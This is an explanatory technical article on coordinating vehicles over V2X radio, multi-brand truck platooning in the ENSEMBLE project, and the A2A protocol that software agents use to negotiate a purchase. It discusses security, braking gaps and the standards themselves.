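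*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) let a vehicle try the second vehicle behind the gap when it could not get help from the first. That second vehicle was the partner in 20–30% of all manoeuvres, and the success rate hardly changed. Trying vehicles further back gained almost nothing. All three studies come from one group using one simulator, so the percentages will not carry over to real roads, but the finding that prediction fails more often than radio seems likely to hold wherever traffic is dense and the radio channel is uncongested.

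SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the first edition of J3186 and covers only messages between vehicles. ETSI's counterpart, TS 103 561, was at draft version 0.0.9 in January 2025, and the June 2026 paper on multiple targets still describes both documents as work in progress. They don't yet match. ETSI's study describes a manoeuvre by the path a vehicle will follow, while J3186 also lets the sender specify a section of road, defined by its position or by the vehicles around it. Both bodies intended to harmonise, but neither specifies how a vehicle should choose which others to ask. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry group, places negotiation and manoeuvre coordination "beyond day 2" in its roadmap, after the services that share status and sensor data.

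### Signatures and short-lived names

Anyone with a suitable radio can transmit a message that appears to come from a braking truck. So that receivers can detect forgeries, vehicles sign their messages under a standard called IEEE 1609.2. Each vehicle holds a secret key and a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the matching public key. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message. The certificate also lists what its holder may send, so an ordinary car cannot pass itself off as an ambulance or a traffic signal.

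If a vehicle used a single permanent certificate, however, anybody could track it by putting receivers along the road. Vehicles therefore carry short-lived pseudonym certificates that don't contain the owner's name or number plate. In the American design, a vehicle gets 20 a week and switches between them about every five minutes, changing its temporary identifier at the same time. European policy allows up to 100 at once, each valid for a week at most. One authority enrols the vehicle and another issues its pseudonyms, so that neither can track the vehicle on its own.

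Changing identifiers protects privacy but makes negotiation harder. If a truck changes its identifier halfway through a merge, it appears to other vehicles as a different truck with no obligations. ETSI suggested letting vehicles keep their identifiers for a fixed period while they carry out a manoeuvre. Longer agreements would reduce privacy more, and trucks that follow one another for hours would need a better solution than pausing the changes.

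If a vehicle's messages turn out to be false, the authorities can revoke its credentials. The American system puts a short code on a revocation list, which lets other vehicles work out all the offender's later pseudonyms but not its earlier ones. In Europe, the authority instead refuses to issue new pseudonyms, so the vehicle remains trusted until its existing ones run out, which can take up to three months. This delay is more serious when the vehicle belongs to an attacker than when its position sensor has failed.

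None of this ensures that a message is true. If the heavily loaded follower signs its false braking figure, the signature is valid, but it proves only that a device with an enrolled key sent exactly that figure. The signature is also valid when a car's satellite receiver is faulty, or when an owner feeds false sensor data into a genuine radio unit. Unless the hardware prevents it, an attacker who gets control of one American unit could also use its 20 valid certificates for the week to imitate 20 vehicles, which security engineers call a Sybil attack.

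### Catching false messages

Receivers therefore need to judge a message's contents as well as its signature. Engineers call this misbehaviour detection, and the simplest methods use physics. A plausibility check tests whether a single message could be true, and would reject one that reported a truck travelling at 400 km/h. A consistency check compares the message with other information, such as the sender's earlier messages, a map, other vehicles' reports or the receiver's own radar.

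Different kinds of false message need different checks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a learning-based detector on several kinds, including the ones here.

- A vehicle that keeps broadcasting the same position while reporting 80 km/h gives itself away within a second, since it should have moved 22 metres.
- Random positions are easier still. A jump of 300 metres between messages a tenth of a second apart implies a speed of 3,000 metres per second.
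- A constant offset is much harder. If the leading truck always reports itself 10 metres further ahead than it is, its messages agree with each other perfectly. The follower would think it had 21 metres of space when it had 11, and only its radar or another vehicle could show otherwise.
- A delayed message contains values that were true when the vehicle measured them. With a one-second delay, they place a truck at 80 km/h 22 metres behind its real position. An honest timestamp would reveal this, but a false one might not.

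Radar helps with the truck directly in front but not with a car hidden behind a building, and hidden vehicles are a large part of the reason for V2X.

When a vehicle does detect misbehaviour, ETSI's TS 103 759 specifies how it should report it to a misbehaviour authority. The report contains the suspicious messages and the check they failed. The reporting vehicle can't invent those messages, because they still carry their senders' signatures. But its own sensors could be wrong, so the authority needs to compare reports from several vehicles before it revokes any vehicle's certificates. These signed reports are close to the reliable record that Singh's public commitments needed, and the authority is an outside body that can impose a penalty.

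Researchers mostly compare detectors on simulated traffic. The VeReMi dataset supplied labelled logs with five kinds of false position (*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, 2026). Its successor, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 attacks on CAMs, several driver profiles, and both city and motorway traffic. It also has fixed training and test sets, so that different teams' scores are comparable.

A high test score can still mislead, because misbehaviour is likely to be rare on the road. Suppose a detector catches 99% of misbehaving vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a test where 30% of the vehicles misbehave, about 98% of its accusations are correct. On a road where one vehicle in a thousand misbehaves, it would catch 99 of the 100 offenders among 100,000 vehicles but also accuse 999 honest vehicles, so only 9% of its accusations would be correct. An authority that revoked certificates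 on that basis would soon do more damage than the attackers. The false-alarm rate per message matters as well. A truck with 50 neighbours, each sending ten messages a second, receives 500 messages a second, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce a false alarm about every two seconds.

A detection score also doesn't show whether any vehicle would have crashed. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* points out that F2MD, a widely used simulation framework, measures how well a system detects and reports attacks, not how the vehicles move. A correct alarm is useless if it arrives after the following vehicle has closed the gap. Some simulators, such as Simutack, let false messages affect the simulated driving, which is a better test for a truck 11 metres behind another.

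The VeReMi attacks also concern status messages. A vehicle that accepted a merge request but made no room would pass every check above if it reported its true position and speed throughout. To catch it, a detector would have to record what the vehicle had agreed to and avoid flagging the many honest vehicles whose manoeuvres fail because the traffic changed.

### Twenty-seven years of argument

In 1999, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, set aside 75 megahertz of spectrum near 5.9 gigahertz for vehicles. The spectrum was for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a technology related to Wi-Fi that hardly any cars had twenty years later.

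The main obstacle to adoption is that a V2X radio is useful only if the other vehicle has one too. If 10% of cars have the radio, both cars have it in about 1% of encounters, and even at 50%, both have it in only 25%. The first buyers pay for equipment that does almost nothing, so no carmaker gains much by going first.

A legal mandate would have solved this. In January 2017 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed to require V2X in all new cars and light trucks, with DSRC as its basis. By then mobile phone engineers had developed a rival radio, C-V2X, from cellular technology, and carmakers were split between the two. NHTSA formally withdrew the proposal in November 2023.

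Europe had a similar but shorter fight. In March 2019 the European Commission adopted rules for connected vehicles that favoured ITS-G5, the European version of the Wi-Fi-based radio, but did not require carmakers to install anything. The telecoms industry and the carmakers that preferred C-V2X objected, and in July the member states rejected the rules in the Council.

Meanwhile, the Wi-Fi industry wanted the American spectrum. The FCC (2020) moved to give 45 of the 75 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and leave 30 for vehicles, which would have to use C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) summarizes the reasons: DSRC had not come into wide use in 20 years, other technology could provide many of the same safety features, and faster Wi-Fi would benefit many people. The first reason is somewhat unfair, since carmakers spent several of those years waiting to learn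 whether the government would require DSRC. State highway officials and the trade group ITS America sued to get the 45 megahertz back and lost in 2022.

The 2024 order settled the technical rules for C-V2X and gave DSRC two more years. The FCC (2025) set the final date for DSRC at December 14, 2026. Utah's transport department told the FCC that it could not switch off its old vehicle units remotely and planned to replace them at night.

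### The case for each radio

Engineers had tested DSRC on roads for years before C-V2X existed. A DSRC radio checks that the channel is clear before it transmits. This method suits messages of irregular size and timing and needs no shared clock, but more transmissions collide when the channel is crowded.

With C-V2X, vehicles reserve regular time slots, which suits messages sent ten times a second, and tests have often found a longer range. Two vehicles can exchange C-V2X messages directly, even with no phone mast in reach. The reservations work less well for messages sent at irregular intervals, and if two vehicles happen to pick the same slot, their messages can collide several times in a row. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *U.S. FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*, the FCC chose C-V2X mostly for industrial reasons: worldwide momentum, parts in common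 with mobile phones, a path to 5G, and growing use by carmakers and public safety agencies.

For vehicles of different makes, which radio they use probably matters less than whether they all use the same one. ETSI designed manoeuvre coordination to work over any radio that is fast and secure enough, but a DSRC truck and a C-V2X truck cannot exchange messages. Choosing C-V2X for every vehicle doesn't entirely solve this. Autotalks, which makes V2X chips, told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 of the cellular standard do not work with one another, and asked it to name specific releases in the rules. T-Mobile and the Institute of Transportation Engineers argued that this would freeze the technology. The FCC sided with them and named no release. It wrote that it expects industry to make equipment from all manufacturers interoperable, and left industry to decide how.

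### Deployment now

China avoided most of this. It reserved 20 megahertz for C-V2X in 2018, when no rival technology was established there. In 2024 it named 20 pilot cities for systems that link vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computers.

Europe still has both radios. Volkswagen has fitted the Wi-Fi-based radio to the Golf since the generation launched in 2019. ETSI also maintains standards for the cellular one. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); NR-V2X and LTE-V2X Access layer* (2025) specifies how to test it. No European law requires carmakers to fit either radio for messages between vehicles.

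In the United States, new licences since February 2025 have covered only C-V2X. In *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024), ITS America welcomed the final rules because agencies and companies could stop relying on temporary waivers, but the FCC described deployment as only just beginning. The spectrum may also be too narrow for advanced uses such as manoeuvre coordination, which the Institute of Transportation Engineers warned "will likely be lost" with only 30 megahertz. Two industry groups asked for another 40 megahertz, but the FCC refused because it considered 30 enough for basic safety services. It gave first priority to messages that protect life, second to public safety, and last to everything else. Bosch had argued for keeping room in the band for platooning, which it considered useful but not strictly a matter of life and death.

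## Multi-brand truck platoons, 2009 to 2026

A lane merge lasts a few seconds, but in a platoon one truck may follow another for hours, too closely for a human driver to react in time. By 2012 European engineers had run such a platoon on a public road with vehicles that a single team had equipped. Trucks of seven makes first drove in one platoon in September 2021, but they stayed about 1.5 seconds apart, too far to save fuel.

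### Platoons from one team, vehicles from many

SARTRE, a European research project that ran from 2009 to 2012, put a professional driver in a lead truck and let the vehicles behind it steer, accelerate and brake automatically. In 2012 a second truck and three cars followed the lead truck along a Spanish motorway at 85 km/h, with gaps of 6 metres, or about a quarter of a second, between vehicles. All five vehicles were Volvos, and one project team had designed the system that linked them.

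In May 2011 nine teams, mostly from universities, brought independently built vehicles to a closed motorway near Helmond in the Netherlands for the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge. The organisers specified the messages, but each team wrote its own control software and had to follow vehicles whose software it had never seen. A second challenge in 2016, with ten teams, added manoeuvres that required vehicles to reply to each other, such as merging two platoons into one lane. These contests showed that vehicles from different teams could cooperate through a shared message format under supervision, with drivers ready to take over.

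Truck makers held the European Truck Platooning Challenge in 2016, in which platoons drove to Rotterdam from several countries. *Truck platooning projects, programs and cooperation groups* (Schmeitz, 2022) reports that the platoons were single-brand. From June 2018, MAN and the logistics company DB Schenker ran two linked MAN trucks between Nuremberg and Munich for seven months. The trucks covered about 35,000 km, driving 15 to 21 metres apart, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 seconds at 80 km/h. The system worked smoothly 98% of the time and cut fuel use by 3–4%. The second driver had to step in about once every 2,000 km (17 or 18 times in all). These results are encouraging, but 35,000 km is far too short a distance to show how often rare, serious events such as brake failures would happen.

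Another truck maker could not simply have adopted one of these systems. Earlier projects had mostly built the coordination between trucks and the control of each truck as a single program (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022, *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck*).

### Following by radio

Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts the truck's speed. It can respond only once the vehicle ahead has measurably slowed. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, the truck ahead also transmits by radio the acceleration it has just commanded from its engine or brakes, so the follower can start braking before its radar detects any change.

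A platoon also has to damp small disturbances. Suppose the leader briefly slows by 2 km/h. If each truck behind exaggerates the change by 20%, the seventh truck slows by 6 km/h, and the traffic behind it may have to brake hard. If each truck passes on only 90% of the change, the seventh slows by about 1 km/h. Engineers call a platoon string stable if disturbances do not grow as they travel down the line. For a ripple in speed with frequency *ω*, the condition is

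(size of the ripple in one truck) / (size of the ripple in the truck ahead) ≤ 1, for every *ω*

If the radio had no delay and each truck accelerated exactly as commanded, this ratio would be 1/√(1 + *h*²*ω*²), where *h* is the time gap in seconds. That is always below 1. For a ripple that repeats about every six seconds (*ω* = 1), a truck following at 1.5 seconds passes on 55% of it, and a truck at 0.3 seconds passes on 96%. The short gap leaves very little margin for radio delays and slow brakes, which push the ratio up.

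String stability suits a multi-brand platoon fairly well because the trucks' ratios multiply. If every truck keeps its ratio at or below 1, the platoon's ratio also stays at or below 1, so each maker can take responsibility for its own truck. But a platoon that passes this test can still crash in an emergency stop, where the result depends on the brakes of two trucks at once.

### What a short gap assumes about the brakes

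At 80 km/h, a 1.5-second gap is 33 metres and a 0.3-second gap is 6.7 metres. A truck travelling at speed *v* that brakes at *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). If the leader can brake at 7 metres per second squared and the follower at 5, they stop in 35 and 49 metres, so the follower needs 14 metres more even if it brakes without delay. A 33-metre gap leaves room for this and for a delay of nearly 0.9 seconds. With a 6.7-metre gap, even if both trucks start braking at the same instant, they collide 2.6 seconds later, with the follower going 19 km/h faster than the leader.

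More generally, a follower whose brakes are no stronger than the leader's needs a time gap of at least

*h* = *τ* + (*v*/2)(1/*a*<sub>follower</sub> − 1/*a*<sub>leader</sub>)

where *τ* is the total delay before its brakes take hold. Radio can shorten *τ*, but the rest depends on the brakes. In this example the second part is 0.64 seconds, so even instantaneous messages would not make a 0.3-second gap safe.

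If both trucks brake equally well, the second part disappears, and the time gap equals the longest delay the follower can have before braking without hitting the leader. At 0.3 seconds, no driver can react in time, and radar has very little time to detect the leader's braking before the follower's brakes must respond. The follower therefore has to act on messages from the other maker's truck as they arrive, and someone must have established beforehand that the follower's brakes are as good as the leader's.

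Mascalchi and colleagues simulated emergency stops from 90 km/h on a dry road. They assumed the lead truck brakes at 8 metres per second squared, roughly the limit for a truck, and allowed for radio delay and the time brakes take to build up force.

| Follower's braking (m/s²) | Time gap needed (s) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

European roadworthiness tests require a braking deceleration of only about 5 metres per second squared, so two legal trucks may need a gap of 1.2 seconds between them. Tyres can matter as much. On a wet road at 80 km/h, a loaded 40-tonne truck with the worst grade of tyre can need 25 metres more to stop than one with the best. Platooning may also weaken the brakes, because a truck following closely gets less cooling air over its discs.

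Putting the truck with the weakest brakes in front would help, but Mascalchi and colleagues found no sensor or algorithm that reliably estimates how hard a truck can brake at a given moment. A truck can measure its maximum grip fairly easily while using all of it, but by then it is already in an emergency stop. The false braking figure in the two-truck example need not be dishonest, since the follower's maker may not have a true figure to send.

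### Why ENSEMBLE kept the driver responsible

The ENSEMBLE project finally put trucks of different makes together in platoons. It ran from June 2018 to March 2022 with 19 partners and €20 million from the European Commission, according to its coordinator, Hoedemaeker, in *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand Platooning for Europe*. The original plan was for trucks to follow each other 0.8 seconds apart, with a driver in each one to take over if something failed.

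The partners dropped that plan because a preliminary hazard analysis in 2019 gave the function the strictest of the four safety grades in ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for failures of electronics and software. The concern was that drivers who get used to automatic braking pay less attention to it, so their average reaction time to a failure could grow to more than 2 seconds. At 80 km/h a truck covers 44 metres in 2 seconds, while a 0.8-second gap is only 18 metres. A system that almost never needed the driver would have required technology that was not ready. The partners therefore defined two functions, which *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022) describes.

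Every truck using the platooning support function has a driver who steers and remains responsible. The shortest gap a driver can choose is 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, depending on the make, as with ordinary adaptive cruise control. Automatic braking is normally limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, partly so that drivers don't come to rely on it. Radio messages allow the system to brake earlier and warn the driver sooner.

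For the trucks that brake at 7 and 5 m/s², the longer gap can prevent a collision. If the follower's driver takes 2 seconds to brake fully, but the support function starts braking at 3.5 m/s² after 0.2 seconds, the follower needs 29 metres more than the leader to stop. The longer gap gives it 33 metres, while a 0.8-second gap would give it 18. If the automatic braking fails completely, the follower needs 59 metres, so safety at the longer gap still depends on an alert driver.

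The platooning autonomous function would have a driver only in the lead truck. The trucks behind would steer and brake for themselves at gaps of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds in dry weather, depending on their brakes. Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* gives a limit of two such followers. ENSEMBLE specified this function but never built it. The self-driving technology was immature, and nobody had worked out how to estimate each truck's braking performance. The function would also have broken European rules on following distance and driver alertness.

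The hazard analysis left out cracked brake discs and other mechanical faults because ISO 26262 does not cover them. Mascalchi and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee maintenance, and that such a fault in a loaded truck at a short distance from another could cause the most severe kind of accident.

### What the seven makes shared

ENSEMBLE's engineers wrote their specification for an imaginary "white-label truck" that had only the features common to all makes: the messages, the data in them, and the procedures for joining and leaving. Each maker kept its own brakes, sensors, antennas, driver display and control software, but the software had to keep the truck at least 0.8 seconds behind the one ahead at all times, avoid amplifying speed changes down the line, and complete a collision warning before braking harder than 3.5 metres per second squared.

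A truck joins from behind, by a procedure that Atanassow, Sjöberg and colleagues (2022), in *Platooning protocol definition and communication strategy*, set out in detail:

1. The truck in front marks itself as joinable in its ordinary status messages.
2. The truck behind calculates the distance from the position and length in those messages and compares it with its own sensors' reading. The two must agree to within about 5 metres. If a vehicle in the next lane is about as far ahead, the truck waits, because it can't tell which one is transmitting.
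3. It sends a join request. If it gets no answer within half a second it repeats the request, and after five attempts it stops trying.
4. If the truck in front accepts, it replies with the newcomer's place in the platoon and the keys for encrypted messages.
5. Both trucks then send control messages 20 times a second, with their position, speed, and actual and intended acceleration.

The second step is necessary because a message with a valid signature could still come from a truck one lane over.

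With the support function, each driver chooses the gap, so the trucks do not negotiate it, and the data they share do not include maximum braking. The autonomous function is closer to the agreement in the two-truck example, because the trucks would exchange estimates of their braking and use them to calculate a safe gap.

Trucks in a platoon do make requests about speed. In an example from Willemsen and colleagues, the lead truck can drive at 89.9 km/h and the one behind it only at 85, so the lead driver settles on 85. A car then cuts through the platoon and leaves a gap that the slower truck can't close. That truck requests 83 km/h, catches up and raises its limit to 85 again. Driving 2 km/h faster than the truck ahead, it would need 54 seconds to make up 30 metres. The truck in front can ignore the request, and the platoon may then drift apart, but nobody is in danger.

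Leaving also takes little negotiation. To leave, a leader sets a flag in its control messages. The truck behind reports that it is preparing, makes more room if necessary, and then reports that it is ready. If no reply comes within 10 seconds, the leader can stop sending anyway. At a 1.5-second gap, the specification does not require the follower to add any distance, because it already has the gap it would keep without radio. Either side can therefore leave almost at once without putting the other at risk, which is an advantage in an agreement between companies.

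### Lost and misread messages

A truck should receive a control message from each neighbour every 50 milliseconds. If no message arrives from one of them for 150 milliseconds, during which the truck travels about 3 metres at 80 km/h, it starts to separate from that neighbour. It warns the driver and may widen the gap. The platoon can then continue as two shorter ones.

The pandemic kept all seven makes from testing together until the final event, in September 2021 at the IDIADA proving ground near Barcelona. Earlier sessions had included at most four companies. The trucks drove as one platoon at the event, but Mascalchi and colleagues list several problems that it and the earlier tests exposed.

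Truck makers interpreted one part of the written protocol differently. When a truck joins or leaves, the others need to update their place in the platoon and the number of trucks. Some makers' software did this as soon as the news arrived, while others' waited until the platoon had switched to a new encryption key. The protocol allowed both. The difference did no harm in this case. The engineers agreed on a temporary fix for the demonstration and left the permanent one to the standards bodies.

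Another problem arises if a truck sends every message twice for reliability. The truck in front may treat the two copies of a join request as separate requests and create a second encryption key. It then encrypts its messages with this second key, which it never sends to the newcomer. Software that recognised duplicates would prevent this.

Two messages in a row can be lost without triggering the timeout, so if a truck sends only one message to announce a planned separation, the neighbouring truck may never receive it. Mascalchi and colleagues suggest repeating such information over several messages.

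The trucks in these tests also never changed their radio identifiers. Vehicles on public roads change theirs regularly, and the protocol would have to handle these changes before anyone could use it commercially.

### A false or faulty truck in the platoon

Suppose the leading truck brakes at 7 metres per second squared while its messages report a steady speed, whether because of an attack, a software fault or deliberate false reporting. A follower with equally good brakes, driving 0.3 seconds behind and relying only on the messages, would hit the leader 1.4 seconds later while going about 35 km/h faster. Radar could prevent the collision only if the follower's brakes took hold within 0.3 seconds. A 1.5-second gap would give the follower's radar and driver five times as long to react and get the brakes working.

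A truck could also report an emergency stop that isn't happening. ENSEMBLE's rules limit the damage, because a radio message alone can trigger braking of at most 3.5 metres per second squared. Harder braking needs confirmation from the follower's own sensors. One second of false braking would slow the follower by 13 km/h, which is unpleasant for the driver behind but much less dangerous than a full stop on a motorway.

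Researchers have tested such attacks mainly in theory and simulation. In 2017 Rens van der Heijden and colleagues at Ulm University simulated three controllers for cooperative cruise control and attacked them by jamming the radio or injecting false data. Some controllers withstood the attacks considerably better than others, but the researchers found effective attacks against all of them. They concluded that platoons need both misbehaviour detection and controllers that degrade gracefully when the data are unreliable.

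A truck can cause harm without sending false messages. In 2015 Soodeh Dadras, Ryan Gerdes and Rajnikant Sharma analysed a platoon in which one vehicle has altered control settings and speeds up and slows down in a chosen rhythm. At the right frequency, this makes the whole platoon oscillate violently enough to cause crashes. They proved that one vehicle can do this from any position. Its messages could all be accurate, so checking them against radar would find nothing wrong. String stability offers limited protection because it requires every truck to meet a condition that the attacker deliberately violates.

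Encryption does not protect against a hostile member either, since every member needs the keys. Mascalchi and colleagues note that a vehicle could join a platoon, leave at once, and keep reading its messages until the next key change, up to a minute later, then do the same again. They also found that signing and checking 20 messages a second strained the equipment. In a stress test with eight trucks and two makers' radio software, the messages no longer kept to their schedule. They suggest that encryption alone is probably enough for control messages. That seems risky between competing companies, because all members share a group key, and without signatures one truck could send messages in another's name.

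The obvious fallback is for a truck to ignore radio messages, rely on its own sensors and widen the gap to the truck ahead. ENSEMBLE's trucks do this when a car cuts in between them. In 2015, Bruce DeBruhl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed that a vehicle should also do this when the vehicle ahead stops behaving as its messages imply.

How well this works depends on the starting gap. To protect the traffic behind, ENSEMBLE limits a truck that is making room to gentle braking of 0.5 metres per second squared and a speed difference of 10 km/h. Under these limits, a truck would take about 12 seconds to go from a 0.3-second gap to a 1.5-second one, and for most of that time it would be too close to stop safely without the messages it had just rejected. Longer platoons take more time if the trucks open their gaps one after another. In one simulation, three trucks needed 40 seconds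 and about 900 metres to go from 0.8 to 1.24 seconds. A platoon would therefore need warning of an icy stretch almost a kilometre in advance.

### Fuel savings, and platooning in 2026

In January 2019, seven months into ENSEMBLE, Daimler Trucks announced that platooning saved less fuel than it had expected, even in perfect conditions. The savings shrank further whenever a platoon broke up and the trucks had to accelerate to rejoin. Supply Chain Dive quoted the company's conclusion that there was "no business case" for long-distance platooning in the United States with new, highly aerodynamic trucks. Martin Daum, who ran Daimler's truck business, had explained earlier that tests on older trucks gave good results, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Newer trucks already had less drag, so platooning saved them less fuel.

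This doesn't contradict MAN's result of 3–4%. At 3.5%, a truck that burns 30,000 litres a year would save about 1,000 litres, but only if it spent all its time in a platoon. According to *Daimler to pull plug on truck platooning* (Shiers, 2019), Daimler stayed in its existing projects but planned no new trials. Daimler's trucks took part in ENSEMBLE's tests.

CORDIS's *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*, the European Commission's summary of ENSEMBLE, reports that the support function did not improve fuel use, because many trucks already follow one another at about 1.5 seconds. The function may make roads safer and drivers more comfortable, but a haulage firm would earn little from it with the gap that the makers could justify. The project found a direct business case only for the autonomous function, mainly because it would save on drivers, but the makers didn't have the brake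 estimates and self-driving software that it needed.

The American company Peloton Technology reached a similar view of what would be profitable. In July 2019 it announced a system in which a driverless truck follows a driven one, SAE reported. Peloton closed in 2021, according to *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022), an SAE editorial that was still optimistic about the technology.

Since then the industry has focused on trucks that drive themselves individually. In 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Volvo trucks with self-driving software from Waabi were hauling freight for a customer in Texas (*Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas*) and that two electric trucks without cabs were running daily between warehouses in Ohio (*Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio*). It also reported that another developer, Kodiak, had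 an agreement for 75 trucks and was preparing to launch driverless trucks on highways (*Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking*).

ENSEMBLE's partners had expected driverless followers to come before fully self-driving trucks, because a truck that follows a human driver doesn't have to choose a route or read traffic lights. A fully self-driving truck needs much more capable software, but its maker doesn't have to rely on a competitor's messages or brakes. The truck can keep a gap that its own sensors can handle, without another company's agreement.

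## Common protocols for software agents, 2025 to 2026

A buyer's agent has to deal with another company to make a purchase. In 2025 and 2026, companies published common protocols that let agents find each other, hand over work and prove that they are authorized to pay. These protocols leave the bargaining almost entirely to free text.

### Why language models revived the problem

The agents of the 1990s could work together only if their designers had agreed on a vocabulary in advance. A language model can interpret requests that no designer anticipated, so a buyer's agent could in principle bargain with any seller's agent that reads English. The buyer's agent still has to find the seller's agent, log in, and keep track of talks that may last for days. Dougherty (2026) observes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that each framework for building agents tends to have its own interface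 for these tasks. Connecting the agents of 20 buyers and 30 sellers pair by pair would take 600 custom connections, whereas with a common protocol each of the 50 companies would build only one.

Google announced the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that by November the stable version was 1.0.1 and a candidate for 1.1 was out.

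A2A connects one agent to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The buyer's agent would use A2A to ask the seller's agent for a price, and the seller's agent might then use MCP to look up how many sensors are in the warehouse. A2A assumes the other agent is opaque, so the buyer's agent sees the answers but not the model, memory or tools behind them. The two protocols overlap in practice, since the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification has long-running tasks that can pause for input, and a company can offer its sales agent as an MCP tool. IAB Tech Lab, which writes standards for online advertising, has published reference agents for buying and selling ads. Rijo reports that these agents use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries.

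### Agent Cards and first contact

An agent that offers its services over A2A must publish an Agent Card, a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the fields. For the sensor seller, the main ones might read as follows:

- **Name and description:** "Sensor Sales Agent", which quotes prices and takes orders for industrial sensors.
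- **Interfaces:** the addresses where the agent accepts messages, in order of preference, each with its message format and A2A version.
- **Capabilities:** whether the agent can stream updates or send notifications, and which extensions to the protocol it supports.
- **Security schemes:** how a client must log in.
- **Skills:** "Quote and sell sensors", with sample requests such as a quote for 500 units by 1 March.

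The card also has an optional field for the organisation that provides the agent. No field identifies the agent's principal or describes what the agent may agree to. If a software firm runs the seller's agent, the card could name that firm, and the buyer would not be able to tell from the card who the seller is.

The buyer's agent can get the card by looking for a file called agent-card.json at a fixed address on the seller's website, querying a registry, or using a card that someone has already put in its settings.

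The buyer's agent, which is the client in A2A, then has to log in using the methods of ordinary web services, such as a secret key or a login token from an identity provider. The specification requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that the client check the server's web certificate, as a browser does. The client must obtain its credentials outside A2A, so two companies that have never dealt with each other usually need some kind of registration before their agents can talk. The seller's agent has a card that identifies it, but the buyer's agent doesn't need one, so the seller knows who the buyer is only as far as the login establishes it.

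Version differences can cause problems even between agents that share a protocol. Ghumare warns that almost every field-level detail in the 2025 guides is now wrong. For example, a state that older agents wrote as "working" is now "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and the card has a new file name. A client must state its version with each request, and a server that can't handle that version must return an error. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* reports that the official JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. During such a gap, a careful company has to support both versions.

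### The sensor purchase, message by message

A2A messages consist of parts, which can hold text, a file or structured data. The remote agent may answer a simple question with a message. For anything longer, it creates a task, which has an identifier and moves through a fixed set of states. "Submitted" and "working" mean the task is under way. "Input required" and "authorisation required" mean it has paused for the client. "Completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected" are final. A task's results are called artifacts and can be documents, images or structured data.

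A2A does not specify how to bargain, but two agents could buy and sell the sensors like this:

1. The buyer's agent reads the seller's card, picks the first interface it can use, and logs in.
2. It sends a message asking for 500 sensors by 1 March and **offering** $32 each. The message has its own identifier but no task identifier, because no task exists yet.
3. The seller's agent creates a task and sets it to "input required". The message attached to this status contains a **counter-offer** of $38, open until Friday.
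4. The buyer's agent sends a second message with the task's identifier and offers $35. The seller's agent answers with "input required" again and a price of $35.50. The agents could go on like this for as many rounds as they wanted.
5. The buyer's agent sends a message accepting $35.50.
6. The seller wants a named person to approve any order above $10,000, so its agent sets the task to "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. The buyer's agent passes this **request for approval** to the purchasing manager, who approves the order on the seller's website.
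7. The seller's agent reserves the stock, attaches an order confirmation for $17,750 as an artifact, and sets the task to "completed".

In step 6, the approval normally travels outside A2A over a secure channel so that no other agent can intercept it. The seller's agent may then continue without telling the buyer's agent, so the buyer's agent has to keep checking the task or ask for updates.

The buyer's internal approvals do not appear in the trace. If the buyer's agent needs permission to go above $35, it can ask its manager while the task waits at "input required", and the seller's agent sees only a delay. This helps the buyer, because a visible request would suggest how close it was to its limit.

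A completed task accepts no more messages. To change the delivery date, the buyer's agent would start a new task, which can share a context identifier with the old one so that both agents can link the two.

### What A2A leaves to free text

Steps 2 to 5 are valid A2A only because the protocol attaches no commercial meaning to them. It has no field for a price, a quantity or an expiry date. The agents could put these in structured data, but one seller might call the price "unitPrice" and another "price_each", and either price might or might not include tax. A2A also doesn't specify whether the seller's $38 offer still stands after the buyer counters with $35.

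A2A also doesn't define when either party is bound. The buyer might be bound when its agent accepts in step 5, when the manager approves in step 6, or when the confirmation arrives in step 7. "Completed" means that the seller's agent has finished its task, not that the parties have made a contract. The cancel operation asks the remote agent to stop work, and fails if the task is already complete. Whether the buyer may withdraw from the purchase depends on the companies' contract or the law.

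If the sensors never arrive, A2A does not help the buyer. Its "failed" status is for tasks that end in an error, and this task ended successfully weeks earlier. The buyer needs evidence from outside the protocol, and the record inside it is weak. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and under the specification, messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". The counter-offer in step 3 is such a message, so a sensible seller would repeat all the terms in the final artifact.

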